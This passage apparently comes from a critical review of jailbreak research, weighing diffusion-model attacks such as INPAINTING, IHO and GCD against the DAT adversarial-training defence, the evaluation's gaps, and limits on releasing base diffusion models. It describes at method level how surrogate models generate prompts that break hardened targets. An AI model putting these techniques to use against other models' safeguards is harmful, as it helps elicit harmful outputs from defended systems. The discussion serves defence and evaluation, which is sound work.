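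DAT trains on prompts inpainted by LLaDA, and it improves most against the INPAINTING attack, which probably uses the same diffusion model. The training and test requests come from different benchmarks, although JailbreakBench took some of its requests from HarmBench. The result therefore shows resistance to one generator's style on mostly new requests, which is useful but narrower than closing the gap between training data and natural language.

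Three of the paper's five authors also worked on INPAINTING. Researchers with a different attack would be more likely to find a weakness, though the overlap is no reason to distrust the numbers. The evaluation omits translated requests and requests in the past tense, although these were the motivating examples and an obvious test.

PAIR is the only other attack in the evaluation that rewrites requests in natural language, and it had only 20 tries. In Hu and colleagues' test, PAIR broke the LAT model on 15% of requests. When Limbach and colleagues gave PAIR 512 tries on the same model, with the same threshold and 40 of the same requests, it succeeded on 68%. The two tests also used different attacker models, but PAIR's low success rates against DAT might rise too if it had more tries.

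The judge is another weak point, because StrongREJECT both selected the training prompts and scored the results. If it underrates some kind of harmful answer, prompts that produce such answers would rarely enter the training set, and the evaluation would also miss those answers. The HarmBench classifier or human raters could check for this.

The hardest test of DAT would be an adaptive attack, which learns from the defended model. IHO is well suited to this because it retrains LLaDA on a target's answers. Limbach and colleagues did not include DAT among their targets, and such a test would not have been independent, since four of the IHO paper's five authors also worked on DAT. On CAT, LAT and circuit breakers, IHO did much better than INPAINTING under StrongREJECT, so INPAINTING's success rate on a hardened model is a poor guide to what a trained attacker could achieve. Turbal and colleagues'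 GCD would be another good test because it also uses feedback from the target, but none of its targets had adversarial training.

Developers could use the same idea for defence. DAT's prompts were chosen because they worked on the original model, and many of them probably stop working early in training. A developer could train the diffusion model against the partly hardened target, collect new prompts that still work, and repeat. Each round would take more compute than DAT's single round of sampling, and the repeated training could further increase over-refusal.

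### Restricting the release of diffusion models

Lüdke and colleagues also propose limiting the attacker's tools instead of changing the target. Because instruction-tuned diffusion models did poorly as surrogates for INPAINTING, they suggest that developers release only instruction-tuned versions, or otherwise suppress the models' ability to invert harmful responses before releasing them. They give no success rates for the instruction-tuned models in their discussion, so it is hard to tell how much protection this would provide, even against INPAINTING.

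Instruction tuning would not stop GCD, an attack for which Turbal and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Dream. Dream follows written instructions in this attack, so it doesn't need the ability that instruction tuning seems to remove.

The restriction could still help, because GCD needs the target's token probabilities and INPAINTING does not. Without base models, attackers would find it harder to use INPAINTING on commercial models with text-only interfaces. They might still run GCD on an open model and try to transfer the prompts to those models.

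The base versions of LLaDA, LLaDA-MoE and Dream are already public, and developers can't take back copies that people have downloaded. The two LLaDA models break the earlier hardened targets on most requests, so restricting future models would matter mainly for targets that resist the current ones, such as models trained with DAT.

LLaDA's instruction tuning masks only the responses, so an attacker with the tuned weights might also be able to restore the lost ability by training further on ordinary question-and-answer pairs with the questions masked. It is not known how much data and computation this would take, and the same uncertainty applies to any other method of suppressing the ability before release.

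The restriction would also hinder defenders. Hu and colleagues needed a public base model to produce DAT's training prompts. A large developer could train its own, but most university researchers and smaller companies could not. Giving vetted researchers access to base models would reduce this problem, as long as the weights didn't leak.

Lüdke and colleagues also encourage developers to test a model's inpainting ability before they release it. Inpainting ability is a better basis for the release decision than whether the model is instruction-tuned, because even base models differ greatly, as Dream's weak results with INPAINTING showed. But Dream would look fairly safe in such a test, even though it is useful to GCD. The test would therefore also have to measure how much the model helps a search that gets feedback from a target.
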